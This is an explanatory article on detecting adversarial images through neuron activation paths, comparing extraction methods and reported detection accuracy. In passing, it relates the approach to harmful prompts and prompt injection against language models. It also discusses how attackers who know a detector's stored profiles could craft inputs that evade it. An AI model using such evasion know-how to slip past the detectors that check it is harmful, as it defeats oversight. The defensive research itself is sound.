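# Detecting adversarial inputs from neuron activation paths, and evasion by attackers who know the paths

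## What is an activation path, and why might an attack change it?

An activation path is the set of neurons in a neural network that contribute most to the network's output for a particular input. To detect tampering, a path detector records which neurons matter for ordinary inputs, identifies those that matter for each new input, and raises an alarm when the new set does not fit the record. Researchers developed the idea between about 2018 and 2020 to protect image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies related ideas to malicious prompts, which are texts meant to make a language model produce harmful output or ignore its instructions. An attacker normally focuses on how the input looks and what the model outputs, and may leave traces in the computation between the two. An attacker who knows about the detector can take those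 traces into account too, and the hard question about path detectors is how much such an attacker can achieve.

### Neurons, partial sums and paths

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron has a number, called its activation, which the network recomputes for every input. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last layer has one neuron for each class. A final step turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

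A partial sum is one input neuron's activation times the connecting weight, which is what that neuron contributes to the next one. *Architecture Support for Robust Deep Learning* (Zhu, 2020), a talk about one path detector, gives the example of a neuron with an activation of 0.46 and five inputs, whose partial sums are 0.21, 0.09, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02. The two largest make up about 65% of the total, so a short description of what activated this neuron could keep only those two inputs. An input neuron can be important without being very active. The largest partial sum here comes from an input with an activation of only 0.1, because its weight is 2.1, while an input with an activation of 1.0 contributes less than half as much.

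An extraction rule repeats this kind of selection layer by layer, for instance from the neuron of the predicted class back towards the pixels. The neurons it selects are the important neurons, and together they form the input's activation path. Some researchers record the connections between neurons instead. The class path for "panda" merges the activation paths of all the training images that the model correctly classifies as pandas. The class paths are the stored profile that the detector checks new inputs against.

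### Adversarial examples, and two ways of resisting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. In the best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to the human eye.

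Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this mostly to many small changes adding up. If a neuron has inputs x and weights w, adding a pattern η to the inputs changes its weighted sum from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker who can shift each input by at most ε increases the sum most by raising inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, because every shift then adds to the sum. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. Suppose ε is 0.007, which in the panda case corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. With 100,000 inputs and weights averaging 0.01 in size (invented figures), the sum grows by 7, although no single input has visibly changed.

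The fast gradient sign method attacks a whole network by adding η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ) to the input. J is the cost, which is high when the output fits the correct class badly, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise J. The attacker moves every pixel a small step, of size ε, in that direction. This step is chosen only for its effect on the final output. The effect has to pass through the middle layers, so neurons there change too, but the method doesn't control which ones.

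Developers can respond in broadly two ways. One is to make the model robust, so that it still labels the altered panda "panda". The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers generate many adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) calls this a brute-force solution. In their version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave original images and altered copies equal weight in the training loss, and kept regenerating the copies as the model changed.

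The other way is to leave the model unchanged and add a detector, which decides for each input whether to trust the model's answer. Given a stop sign altered to be read as a yield sign, a robust model would still output "stop". A detector would only warn that "yield" is suspect, and the car would still need a sensible way to respond. Detection is a less ambitious goal, which is part of its appeal. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe researchers turning to detection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed. A detector can also introduce errors by rejecting an unaltered input that the model classified correctly.

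### The analogy with program paths

The idea of looking at paths comes from software engineering. A conventional program consists of basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from beginning to end without branching. The input determines which blocks run and in what order. Ball and Larus (1999), in *Programs Follow Paths*, argued that these sequences of blocks, called paths, are an effective way to capture a program's behavior as it runs. Ball and Larus (1996), in *Efficient Path Profiling*, had presented a fast algorithm for counting how often each path through a routine executes. Programmers can use the counts to speed up the code that runs most or to find paths their tests have missed.

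Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) applied this to neural networks in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*. They treated the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and looked for the part of the graph that carries most of the computation for a given image. In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, built a detection system on the same comparison, using important neurons in place of executed blocks.

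The analogy with running code is useful but loose. A block of code either runs or does not, but a standard image classifier computes every neuron for every image, so there is no path until someone chooses a rule for how large a contribution must be to count. Different rules can give different paths for the same image. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a related difficulty. Its method searched for the smallest set of neurons sufficient to preserve a prediction, but that set was not always unique because neurons sometimes have similar roles.

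The second source of looseness is that a class path merges the paths of many images. Path profiling in software records whole paths because counts of single branches cannot reconstruct them. If a routine contains two successive choices between left and right, and each of the four branches runs 50 times in 100 executions, the program may have taken only the left-left and right-right paths, or only left-right and right-left. The class path of Gan and colleagues likewise discards which neurons were important together. It has one bit per neuron, set to 1 if the neuron was important for at least one correctly classified training image of the class. Suppose neurons A and B are important for one panda image, and C and D for another. An input for which A and D are important then fits the panda profile perfectly, though no panda image in the training data used that combination. Merging lets the profile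 accommodate normal variation among pandas, but it also gives an attacker more combinations that pass.

### Two different hypotheses

The hypothesis for images is that an altered image predicted as class t reaches that prediction through neurons that real images of t seldom use. This assumes that images of one class tend to share important neurons while different classes use noticeably different ones, which Qiu and colleagues call path specialization. It also assumes that a successful attack changes the prediction without reproducing the path that normally leads to it. The first assumption could hold without the second. If an altered panda image perfectly imitated a gibbon's path, it would evade the detector no matter how distinct the two classes' paths were.

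There is some reason to expect the second premise to hold for ordinary attacks, because the altered photograph still contains a panda, most of its pixels have barely changed, and the attacker has optimised only the output. Cao and colleagues traced the path of a panda image that an attack had caused a network to label "monkey". The path first followed that of the original panda image, then diverged from it, and in a later layer began to merge with the path of real monkey images. They attributed the error to neurons that failed to respond to the outline of one of the panda's ears and to others that wrongly responded as if to a monkey's face. The case shows how a mismatch could arise, but it is a weak test of the general claim because their aim was to explain single errors. They had also constrained the extraction so that the paths of normal and altered images would share groups of neurons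 where possible, which made the points of divergence and merging easier to find. If an altered image must end up using the target class's neurons to receive its label, the mismatch has to appear in the layers before the paths merge.

Qiu and colleagues measured path similarity in LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Path similarity is the share of an image's activation path that lies inside the class path of the predicted class. Almost all normal images that had not been used to build the profile scored 1, while most adversarial images scored lower. Handwritten digits are among the easiest cases in the field. High scores for normal images are also expected, because the merged class path is much larger than the path of any one image, so the important result is that adversarial images scored lower.

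A path is suspicious only when it doesn't match the model's prediction. For example, a path typical of pandas is unremarkable if the model outputs "panda" but suspicious if it outputs "gibbon".

A language model generates text piece by piece and has no short list of classes whose profiles a path can be checked against. The hypothesis for language models is instead that harmful or manipulative text uses different components of the model from benign text. These components may be neurons or, in a mixture-of-experts model, larger subnetworks called experts, with a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The comparison is between the two kinds of input, regardless of what the model outputs.

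Evidence for the image hypothesis therefore gives little support to the language hypothesis. The model misrecognizes the altered panda, but a plain request for instructions to make a poison involves no misrecognition. The model may process the request exactly as its wording warrants, and the problem is what the user wants. A difference in paths is also harder to interpret, because harmful prompts tend to concern different subjects from harmless ones. A detector that had only learned to recognize talk of poisons would also flag a toxicologist. Attacks are even harder to distinguish from legitimate instructions in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction when the user types it and an attack when it appears in the page.

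### What the attacker knows

A claim that a detector works means little unless it specifies what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the model. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters, and can search for an input that fools both the model and the detector.

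A limited-knowledge attacker knows that a path detector compares an input's path with class paths, and perhaps knows the rule for extracting them, but lacks the stored class paths and the cut-off for raising an alarm. A perfect-knowledge attacker has those as well. An attack designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works is called an adaptive attack. Gan and colleagues point out that knowing the defence is separate from knowing the model. An attacker may have every weight of the classifier (a white-box attack) and still not know that anyone is checking paths.

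The levels of attacker knowledge are ordered, so a result at one level can make testing at another unnecessary. A detector that misses attacks from people unaware of it will not do better against people who know about it. Carlini and Wagner also reason that if an attack with perfect knowledge fails, one with limited knowledge will fail too. This inference depends on the quality of the failed attack, because the failure of a poorly designed attack is little evidence that others would fail, even if the attacker had perfect knowledge.

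### How to score a detector

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a score, such as path similarity, and flag an input when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold flags more attacks but also more benign inputs, so either rate means little without the other.

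A detector's usefulness also depends on the proportion of attacks among real inputs. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On an average day, it catches nine attacks and raises about 500 false alarms. The same detector would look very good on test sets split evenly between adversarial and benign inputs, which Gan and colleagues used, as is common in this research.

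To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen attack than to a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gan and colleagues mostly report AUC under the name "accuracy", so an accuracy of 0.9 in their paper does not mean that the detector classified 90% of inputs correctly. AUC does not depend on how rare attacks are, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that reject half of all benign inputs. It also depends on which attacks the testers chose. A detector can have an AUC close to 1 against attackers who are unaware of it,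 but 0.5 or below against an attacker who has made the input look more typical of its class than benign inputs do.

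## How is a path extracted and compared with a stored profile?

A path detector has a rule for extracting a path and a method for comparing that path with the stored profile. Three methods published between 2018 and 2020 introduced most of the design choices that still arise in later detectors. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, searched for the parts of a network that are necessary for its prediction on a given image. Qiu and colleagues traced contributions backwards from the predicted class, and Gan and colleagues adapted that tracing into Ptolemy, a family of procedures that need less computation.

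### Gates on channels

The networks that Wang and colleagues studied consist mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, which might respond to a patch of fur wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues multiply each channel's outputs by a number called a gate, written λ. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged, a gate of 0 removes it, and a gate above 1 amplifies it. They keep the network's own weights fixed.

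For one image at a time, the method looks for gates that are mostly zero but still produce the original prediction. It minimises

L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ·Σ|λ|, with every λ ≥ 0.

Here f(x) is the set of class probabilities p₁, …, pₘ that the unmodified network assigns to image x, and f(x; Λ) is the set q₁, …, qₘ that it assigns with the gates in place. L is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The other term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each gate. The constant γ, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05, sets the weight of this penalty. They rule out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's output and distort the computation they want to describe.

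All gates start at 1, and the method takes 30 gradient steps. Each step moves every gate slightly in the direction that lowers the objective and resets any gate that has fallen below 0. The method then checks whether the network still predicts the same class. After the last step, it keeps the gate values that gave the lowest objective among the steps where the prediction had not changed. If there was no such step, it sets every gate back to 1 and treats the whole network as the path.

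Each step moves a gate by 0.1 times the gradient plus nine tenths of the previous movement. If a gate has no effect on the prediction, only the penalty moves it, and with these settings it falls from 1 to 0 in 29 steps. Thirty steps are therefore just enough to remove channels that don't affect the prediction, while the cross-entropy term counteracts the penalty on channels that do.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, an average of 13.5% of the channels kept a gate above zero. The share was 22.4% in the older and smaller AlexNet and 12.0% in the deeper ResNet-50, according to the paper's supplementary material. They compared this with removing channels in batches, starting with the least active, until the prediction changed, which left about 89% of VGG-16's channels in place.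 The comparison favours the gates, because they can grow to make up for lost channels and can recover after a step that changes the prediction. In a better test, they started from the full network and switched off only the 1% of each path's channels with the largest gates. Losing these channels, which made up 0.13% of the total, cut VGG-16's accuracy by about 34%, which suggests that the gates find channels on which the prediction depends.

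This procedure does not use the true label. If an attack has made the network output "gibbon" for an image of a panda, the gates pick out the channels that support "gibbon", which are the ones a detector needs to examine.

Wang and colleagues use an ordinary classifier instead of a stored profile for each class. They join all the gates into one list of numbers, about 4,000 for VGG-16, and train the classifier to tell whether a list came from a real image or an adversarial example. Training requires adversarial examples, and the classifier learns whatever differences those particular examples show. Wang and colleagues made theirs with a repeated form of the fast gradient sign method, taking ten steps of size 0.01 towards a chosen wrong class. They left out attacks that accept any wrong class, because these usually end at a class similar to the right one. When they pushed a picture of a tabby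 cat towards "tiger cat", the gates for the two classes overlapped so much that the change of path was hard to see.

### Tracing contributions back from the prediction

The effective path of Qiu and colleagues needs no search. It starts from the last layer, where the neuron of the predicted class is the only important one, and ranks the partial sums that make up that neuron's value. It then keeps the fewest partial sums that together reach a chosen share, θ, of the value. For a neuron with value n, inputs xₖ and weights wₖ, the rule is to find the smallest set K for which

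Σ xₖwₖ ≥ θ·n, summing over the inputs k in K.

The inputs in K are the important neurons of the layer below, and the procedure repeats for each of them until it reaches the pixels. In a convolutional layer, a neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, so the ranking covers only that patch. Each partial sum belongs to one connection, so the procedure yields a set of connections as well as the neurons they join.

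Suppose a neuron has a value of 1.0, made up of partial sums of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and θ is 0.6. The largest partial sum is less than 0.6, but adding the next gives 0.8, so the rule selects the first two inputs. It would select one input if θ were 0.5 and three if θ were 0.9. The rule then ranks the partial sums of each of the two selected neurons. If it selects three inputs for each, with one in common, the next layer down has five important neurons.

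The rule leaves out inputs that lower a neuron's value. Suppose the partial sums are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, for a total of 0.6. With θ at 0.9, the target is 0.54, which the first input covers alone. The negative input never enters the path, although the neuron's value would double without it. An attack that silences neurons that normally count against "gibbon" could therefore leave little trace where it acts. The gates of Wang and colleagues can register such a channel, because removing it would change the output probabilities.

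The class path is P_c = ∪ P(x), where P(x) is the path of image x and the union runs over the correctly classified training images of class c. At each layer, Qiu and colleagues measure how similar a new image's path is to the class paths of the network's first- and second-ranked classes. A classifier uses these similarities to decide whether the image is adversarial.

Comparing the input's path with the runner-up class's profile adds information because an attack often leaves the true class in second place. An altered photograph of a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon may fit the gibbon path poorly and the panda path unusually well. An unusual but unaltered photograph of a gibbon may also fit the gibbon path poorly, but there is little reason to expect it to fit the panda path.

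Keeping the layers separate also prevents large layers from hiding mismatches in small ones. For example, a path might have 90 important neurons in an early layer, all inside the class path, and 10 in a late layer, of which only 4 are inside. If the layers are pooled, 94 of the 100 neurons fit and the image looks normal. If they are compared separately, the similarity is 1.0 in the early layer but only 0.4 in the late layer, a clear warning that the image may be adversarial.

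### Bitmasks and a similarity score

Gan and colleagues use the same backward rule for the basic version of Ptolemy but store only neurons. An activation path becomes a bitmask, a row of bits in which a 1 marks an important neuron, and a bitwise OR merges the masks of the training images into the class path. The path similarity of an image x that the network assigns to class c is

S = ‖P(x) & P_c‖₁ / ‖P(x)‖₁,

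where & keeps the bits that are 1 in both masks and ‖·‖₁ counts the 1s.

An image with nine of its ten important neurons inside the class path has a similarity score of 0.9, and one with six of ten inside scores 0.6. Ptolemy passes this score to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, rather than using a fixed cut-off such as 0.8, which would flag the second image and pass the first. The forest has 100 trees with an average depth of 12. It learns from labelled examples which scores to flag, so Ptolemy too needs some adversarial examples before it can run, even though its class paths come entirely from normal images.

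The denominator is the size of the image's own path, so an image isn't scored lower for using only part of the class path. No single image uses every neuron that a whole class of images uses. The Jaccard index, an alternative measure, divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. If the class path in the example contained 40 neurons, the Jaccard index would be 9/41, or 0.22, for the first image and 6/44, or 0.14, for the second. Even an image whose ten neurons all lay inside the class path would score only 0.25.

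Each of Ptolemy's bits belongs to one neuron at one position, so a panda on the left of the picture sets different bits from a panda on the right, and the class path has to include both sets to cover both cases. The gates of Wang and colleagues each cover a whole channel, so a gate has the same meaning wherever the panda appears. Using channels also reduces the number of values, which for VGG-16 Wang and colleagues put at about 4,000 for their method and about 13 million for an earlier method with a gate on every neuron. Cao and colleagues also moved from single neurons to whole channels when they looked for the smallest set that preserves a prediction, because searching over millions of neurons was impractical.

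### Direction, thresholds and layers

Backward extraction starts from the network's prediction, so it can't begin until the network has produced one. It also has to rank and add up many partial sums. Gan and colleagues therefore offer three settings that reduce or hide this work, with some loss of accuracy.

The first setting is the direction. In forward extraction, the detector picks out the important neurons of a layer as soon as the network has computed it, while the network goes on to the next layer. The detector can't yet tell which neurons the next layer will rely on, so it takes those with the largest activations. In the five-input example from the talk on Ptolemy, the input that contributed most was the least active, so forward extraction would rank it last. Liu and colleagues (2018), in the first version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which Cao and colleagues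 later extended, found a similar mismatch in a real network given an image of a sheepdog. The most active neuron responded to balls, which are of little use for recognising a sheepdog, and the second most active responded to dogs' heads. Forward extraction therefore only approximates the backward rule, and it may well select neurons that the prediction does not depend on.

Another setting is whether the threshold is cumulative or absolute. The rule based on θ is cumulative because it adds up partial sums until they reach a set share of the total. An absolute threshold, φ, selects every input whose partial sum is above a fixed value, which takes one comparison per input and no sorting. In the earlier example, φ = 0.2 selects the same two inputs as θ = 0.6. The two rules can select different inputs when overall activity changes. If a darker version of the picture halved all four partial sums,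 to 0.25, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, the cumulative rule would still select two inputs, but φ = 0.2 would select only one. An absolute threshold therefore makes the path depend on how strongly the network responds, as well as on which neurons account for the response.

Developers can also choose which layers to read. Backward extraction can stop before it reaches the first layer, and forward extraction can start at a later one. For AlexNet, Gan and colleagues got virtually the same accuracy from the last three layers as from all eight. This is a little surprising given what Wang and colleagues found when they compared the gates of adversarial and normal images in VGG-16. An adversarial image's gates resembled those of the original image in the early layers and those of the target class in the late layers. If that held fully, the late layers would be the worst place to look for a mismatch. The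 resemblance in the late layers may be loose enough to leave a detectable gap, or AlexNet may behave differently from VGG-16. The two groups also used different measures. Wang and colleagues correlated gates across channels, while Gan and colleagues checked single neurons against a union.

Gan and colleagues tested four combinations. Three use one rule throughout: backward with cumulative thresholds, backward with absolute thresholds, and forward with absolute thresholds. The fourth is a backward hybrid, with absolute thresholds in the first half of the network and cumulative ones in the second half. The thresholds can differ from layer to layer, but Ptolemy does not allow both directions in one network, because the selections would not match at the layer where they met. The developer has to build the class paths with the same rule that the detector will apply to new images, so changing θ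 or the direction means profiling the training data again.

### What the stored profile keeps

Because a class path is a union, adding a new training image takes one more OR operation and no recalculation. But a union never loses neurons, so those added by a single odd picture stay and count as much as neurons that every picture of the class uses. Wang and colleagues found such a picture in ImageNet when they grouped photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, by their gates. It had been rotated, and its path differed drastically from the rest.

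With enough training images, the union also includes neurons that are rarely important. Suppose a neuron is important for 1% of panda pictures. The chance that it appears in the class path is 63% after 100 pictures and over 99.99% after 1,000. Gan and colleagues observed that class paths begin to level off at around 100 images and that further images do not fill the whole mask. This suggests that there are too few rarely important neurons to make the profile useless. A profile that stored how often each neuron was important, instead of a single bit, would avoid the problem but would need more memory and a more complicated comparison.

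The score measures how much of an image's path lies inside the class path, so unexpected neurons lower it but the absence of expected ones does not. A picture that activates nothing associated with a panda's face still scores 1 if every neuron in its path lies inside the panda path, even if there is only one. A larger class path also makes a high score easier to reach for any image, benign or not, which gives an attacker who knows the profile more neurons to use without lowering the score.

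The comparison also depends on the network classifying benign images correctly. AlexNet correctly classifies only 55% of ImageNet test images. If it misclassifies an unaltered photo of one animal as another, the detector compares the path with the wrong animal's profile and may raise an alarm. The alarm might still be useful because the classification was wrong, but it is not evidence of an attack.

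These properties explain why θ cannot simply be set high to capture more of the computation. A low θ gives short paths that leave out much of what supports the prediction. A high θ adds neurons with small contributions, many of which contribute for all sorts of images, so the unions for different classes share more neurons. On AlexNet, Gan and colleagues found that a middle value worked best, with an AUC of 0.86 at θ = 0.1, 0.94 at θ = 0.5 and 0.91 at θ = 0.9. Individual paths remain sparse even at θ = 0.9, with generally fewer than 5% of neurons important for any one image, but merging the paths of many images makes the class paths large enough to overlap.

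### How distinct are class paths?

Qiu and colleagues and Gan and colleagues tested path specialization by comparing class paths with one another.

| Network | Images | Average similarity between class paths | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 41.5% | – |
| Inception-V4 | ImageNet | 28.8% | – |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 65.1% |
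| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | about 50% | – |

The LeNet figure comes from Qiu and colleagues and the rest from Gan and colleagues. The AlexNet average is for ten randomly chosen classes. Across all 1,000 classes, no pair was more than 44% similar. Gan and colleagues attribute the higher figure for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to the resemblance between classes such as cat and dog.

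That explanation fits poorly with how little the figures vary. If resemblance were the main cause, cat and dog in CIFAR-10 should overlap far more than dissimilar classes such as aeroplane and frog, yet the most similar pair is only about four points above the average. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and still no pair exceeds 44%. It seems more likely that most of the overlap consists of neurons that all classes use, and that ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 has more of them. The results of Wang and colleagues with tabby and tiger cats do show an effect of resemblance, but they used gates on channels, which may reflect the content of an image more directly than single neurons at fixed positions.

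An average similarity between class paths is difficult to interpret without the size of the paths, because larger paths overlap more by chance. If two class paths each held a random half of the network's neurons, a quarter of all neurons would be in both paths and three quarters in at least one, giving a Jaccard index of 33%. If each held a random three quarters, the index would be 60%. These values are close to the figures for AlexNet and ResNet18, respectively. If the real class paths are much smaller than in these examples, their overlap is well above chance and reflects a shared core. If they are about as large, they are no more specialised than random selections would be.

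The averages also make the gap available to a detector look wider than it is. If we again assume that the figures are Jaccard indices and that the two class paths are equally large, each class path shares about 53% of its neurons with the other at 36.2%, and about 76% at 61.2%. An image whose important neurons were a random sample of its own class path would then score around 0.53 against another class's path in AlexNet and 0.76 in ResNet18. The true scores are probably higher, because neurons common to many classes are likely to appear in more images' paths. For CIFAR-10, the detector has to distinguish a normal image that scores near 1 from a mismatched one that might score 0.8 or more.

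### Other ways to choose and store a path

Later methods change either what the profile contains or how the detector compares an image with it. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, learn one set of gates for each class instead of one for each image. For the class "panda", they train the gates on all the panda pictures and an equal number of others, and the gates must preserve the network's yes-or-no output on whether a picture shows a panda. This produces a reduced network for each class. A detector runs the image through the reduced networks and measures how far the resulting activations lie from each class's average, allowing for how much those activations normally vary. The compute-intensive optimisation happens once, before the detector goes into use, whereas the original method repeats its 30 steps for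 every image it checks.

This detector compares the strength of activations, which a bitmask throws away. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) gives a reason to keep that information. In a CIFAR-10 network, it found that only about 20 to 40 neurons were relevant to a class for both clean images and adversarial images aimed at that class. It hypothesizes that an attack works by changing the pattern of activity among neurons that the class already uses. To the extent that this is true, a test that checks only which neurons are in the path would miss the change. *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection* keeps the bitmask but extracts the path by ranking neurons by their SHAP values, which divide up a model's output among the components that contributed to it. Its preliminary results on CIFAR-10 improved as it included more layers.

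A more radical departure comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*. Their path has exactly one neuron per layer, or one channel in a convolutional layer, whose activations they average. For LeNet with five layers, an image is thus reduced to five numbers. A technique called support vector domain description encloses the values that normal training images of a class produce in the smallest possible sphere, while letting a few outliers fall outside. It minimises

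R² + (1/(nν))·Σξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where a is the centre, R the radius, n the number of training images, xᵢ the list of path values for image i, and ξᵢ the amount by which that image may exceed the boundary. The constant ν sets how cheap such exceptions are. A new image whose values fall too far outside the sphere is suspect.

The path comes from a search loosely modelled on evolution. The search starts with a random neuron in each layer, replaces one of them at random, and fits a new sphere. It keeps the replacement if the detector now catches more anomalies while still accepting 95% of normal images. Zhao and colleagues repeat this to obtain 21 paths for each class and combine their results by voting. A "critical" neuron is one that helps to separate normal images from anomalies, whether or not the prediction depends on it. The search needs examples of anomalies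 to find such neurons, so the profile depends on which attacks its developers had available.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate the choice of neurons from the method of comparison. They drew 21 random paths, each with one neuron per layer, from the merged class paths of Qiu and colleagues and scored them with spheres instead of path similarity. For fast gradient sign attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.73 to almost 1. For a stronger, repeated gradient attack on a VGG network, it fell from 0.95 to 0.89. The comparison method can therefore matter as much as the extraction method, and neither comparison method was better for every attack.

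## How accurate are path detectors against ordinary attacks, and what do they cost to run?

An ordinary attack tries to fool the classifier without accounting for any detector. Against such attacks, the path detectors of 2018 to 2020 achieved AUCs of roughly 0.82 to 0.95 on the image classifiers of their time. The scores depended heavily on which attacks the testers chose, and the most accurate versions took many times longer to run than the classifier.

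### Targeted attacks on VGG-16

Wang and colleagues tested their detector on VGG-16. They took 1, 5 or 10 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, made an adversarial version of each photograph, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the adversarial versions by their gates. The test set had one new photograph per class, along with its adversarial version. They used only targeted attacks, which alter an image to make the network predict a particular wrong class, and assigned the targets by shuffling the list of classes.

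The AUC ranged from 0.879, for a random forest with one training photograph per class, to 0.919, for gradient boosting with five. Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Increasing the number of photographs to ten per class made little difference, and gradient boosting scored 0.915. Wang and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.847 for an earlier detector that looked for inconsistent features.

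These AUCs come from a test that favored the detector. The training and test attacks came from the same algorithm with the same settings, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would handle a different attack. Most target classes were also unrelated to the picture, and the test left out untargeted attacks, which tend to end at similar classes with similar paths.

### Untargeted attacks, patches and noise

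Qiu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks using five methods. Two were the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which repeats it in smaller steps. DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner both look for a small total change to the image, and JSMA changes only a few pixels.

The detector's score for an image was a weighted sum over the network's layers:

J = Σ ωₗ·Sₗ − Σ ω′ₗ·S′ₗ.

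Sₗ is the path similarity in layer l for the predicted class. S′ₗ is the same measure for the runner-up class, using a path traced back from that class's neuron. The weights ωₗ and ω′ₗ cannot be negative. The detector flags an image if J falls below a threshold. Qiu and colleagues pooled the adversarial examples from all the attacks, fitted the weights on 10% of them and tested the detector on the other 90%. Generating attacks on ImageNet was so slow that they attacked only the first test image in each class.

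On LeNet, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95. On AlexNet, it was 0.85 to 0.86 for most attacks but only 0.82 for the basic iterative method. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this method changes every pixel repeatedly and so affects the runner-up class's path differently from the other attacks. On ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.89, which they attribute to the network having more layers.

A targeted version of the Carlini and Wagner attack was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.94 on AlexNet. Forcing a particular label takes a larger change to the image than causing any wrong label. This is another reason to think Wang and colleagues' figures would have been lower on untargeted attacks. When Qiu and colleagues ran both methods on AlexNet, their weighted sum did better on every untargeted attack than even a random forest using Wang and colleagues' gates. The gap was smaller on the targeted attacks.

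The gates did slightly better on two unusual kinds of input, patches and random images. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous picture that makes a classifier give the wrong answer when placed over part of a scene. Qiu and colleagues' method became more accurate as the patch grew, with an AUC of 0.9 when the patch was half the size of the image. The detector therefore worked best on patches that a person checking the images would notice without it.

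For random images, which contain nothing recognizable, the detector had an AUC of 0.91 on AlexNet and flagged about 94% of those given to LeNet. A path detector can therefore catch inputs that don't resemble the training data, such as the output of a broken camera. This is useful, but it means that an alarm alone doesn't show that an attack occurred.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether their detector could recognize attacks missing from its training data. They started with a few types of attack in the training set, added the others one by one, and measured the AUC on every type at each stage. Their detector did well on types it had not yet seen, whereas a linear model using Wang and colleagues' gates improved abruptly on targeted attacks once the training set included them. The detector's low-dimensional input probably helps. AlexNet has eight layers, so the weighted sum uses about 16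 numbers, while the gates supply 1,152, which makes it much easier to learn quirks of a particular attack. However, the test covers only a narrow range of new attacks, because none was designed to keep the path normal.

### Ptolemy's results

Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy on the same five untargeted methods and mostly report an average across them. The figure of 0.94 for AlexNet at θ = 0.5 is one such average, for backward extraction with cumulative thresholds. The three backward variants scored up to 0.02 above the effective path of Qiu and colleagues and up to 0.1 above the gates. The forward variant scored 0.03 below the effective path because it chooses neurons by their own activation instead of their contribution to the prediction.

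On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, every variant scored 0.14 to 0.16 higher than the gates and either exceeded the effective path or scored within 0.01 of it. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, backward extraction with cumulative thresholds scored 0.900, compared with 0.898 for the effective path.

These differences between Ptolemy and the effective path are too small to mean much. Gan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 for the effective path on AlexNet against the Carlini and Wagner attack. Qiu and colleagues, who invented the method, had reported no more than 0.86 for untargeted attacks on the same network. The final classifier most likely explains the gap. Qiu and colleagues' main results use the weighted sum, although they found that a random forest did better, and Gan and colleagues use a random forest. The two groups may also have attacked different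 images. Since the AUC for the same extraction method differed by about 0.08 between two papers that share several researchers, a lead of 0.02 within one of them could easily be due to the set-up.

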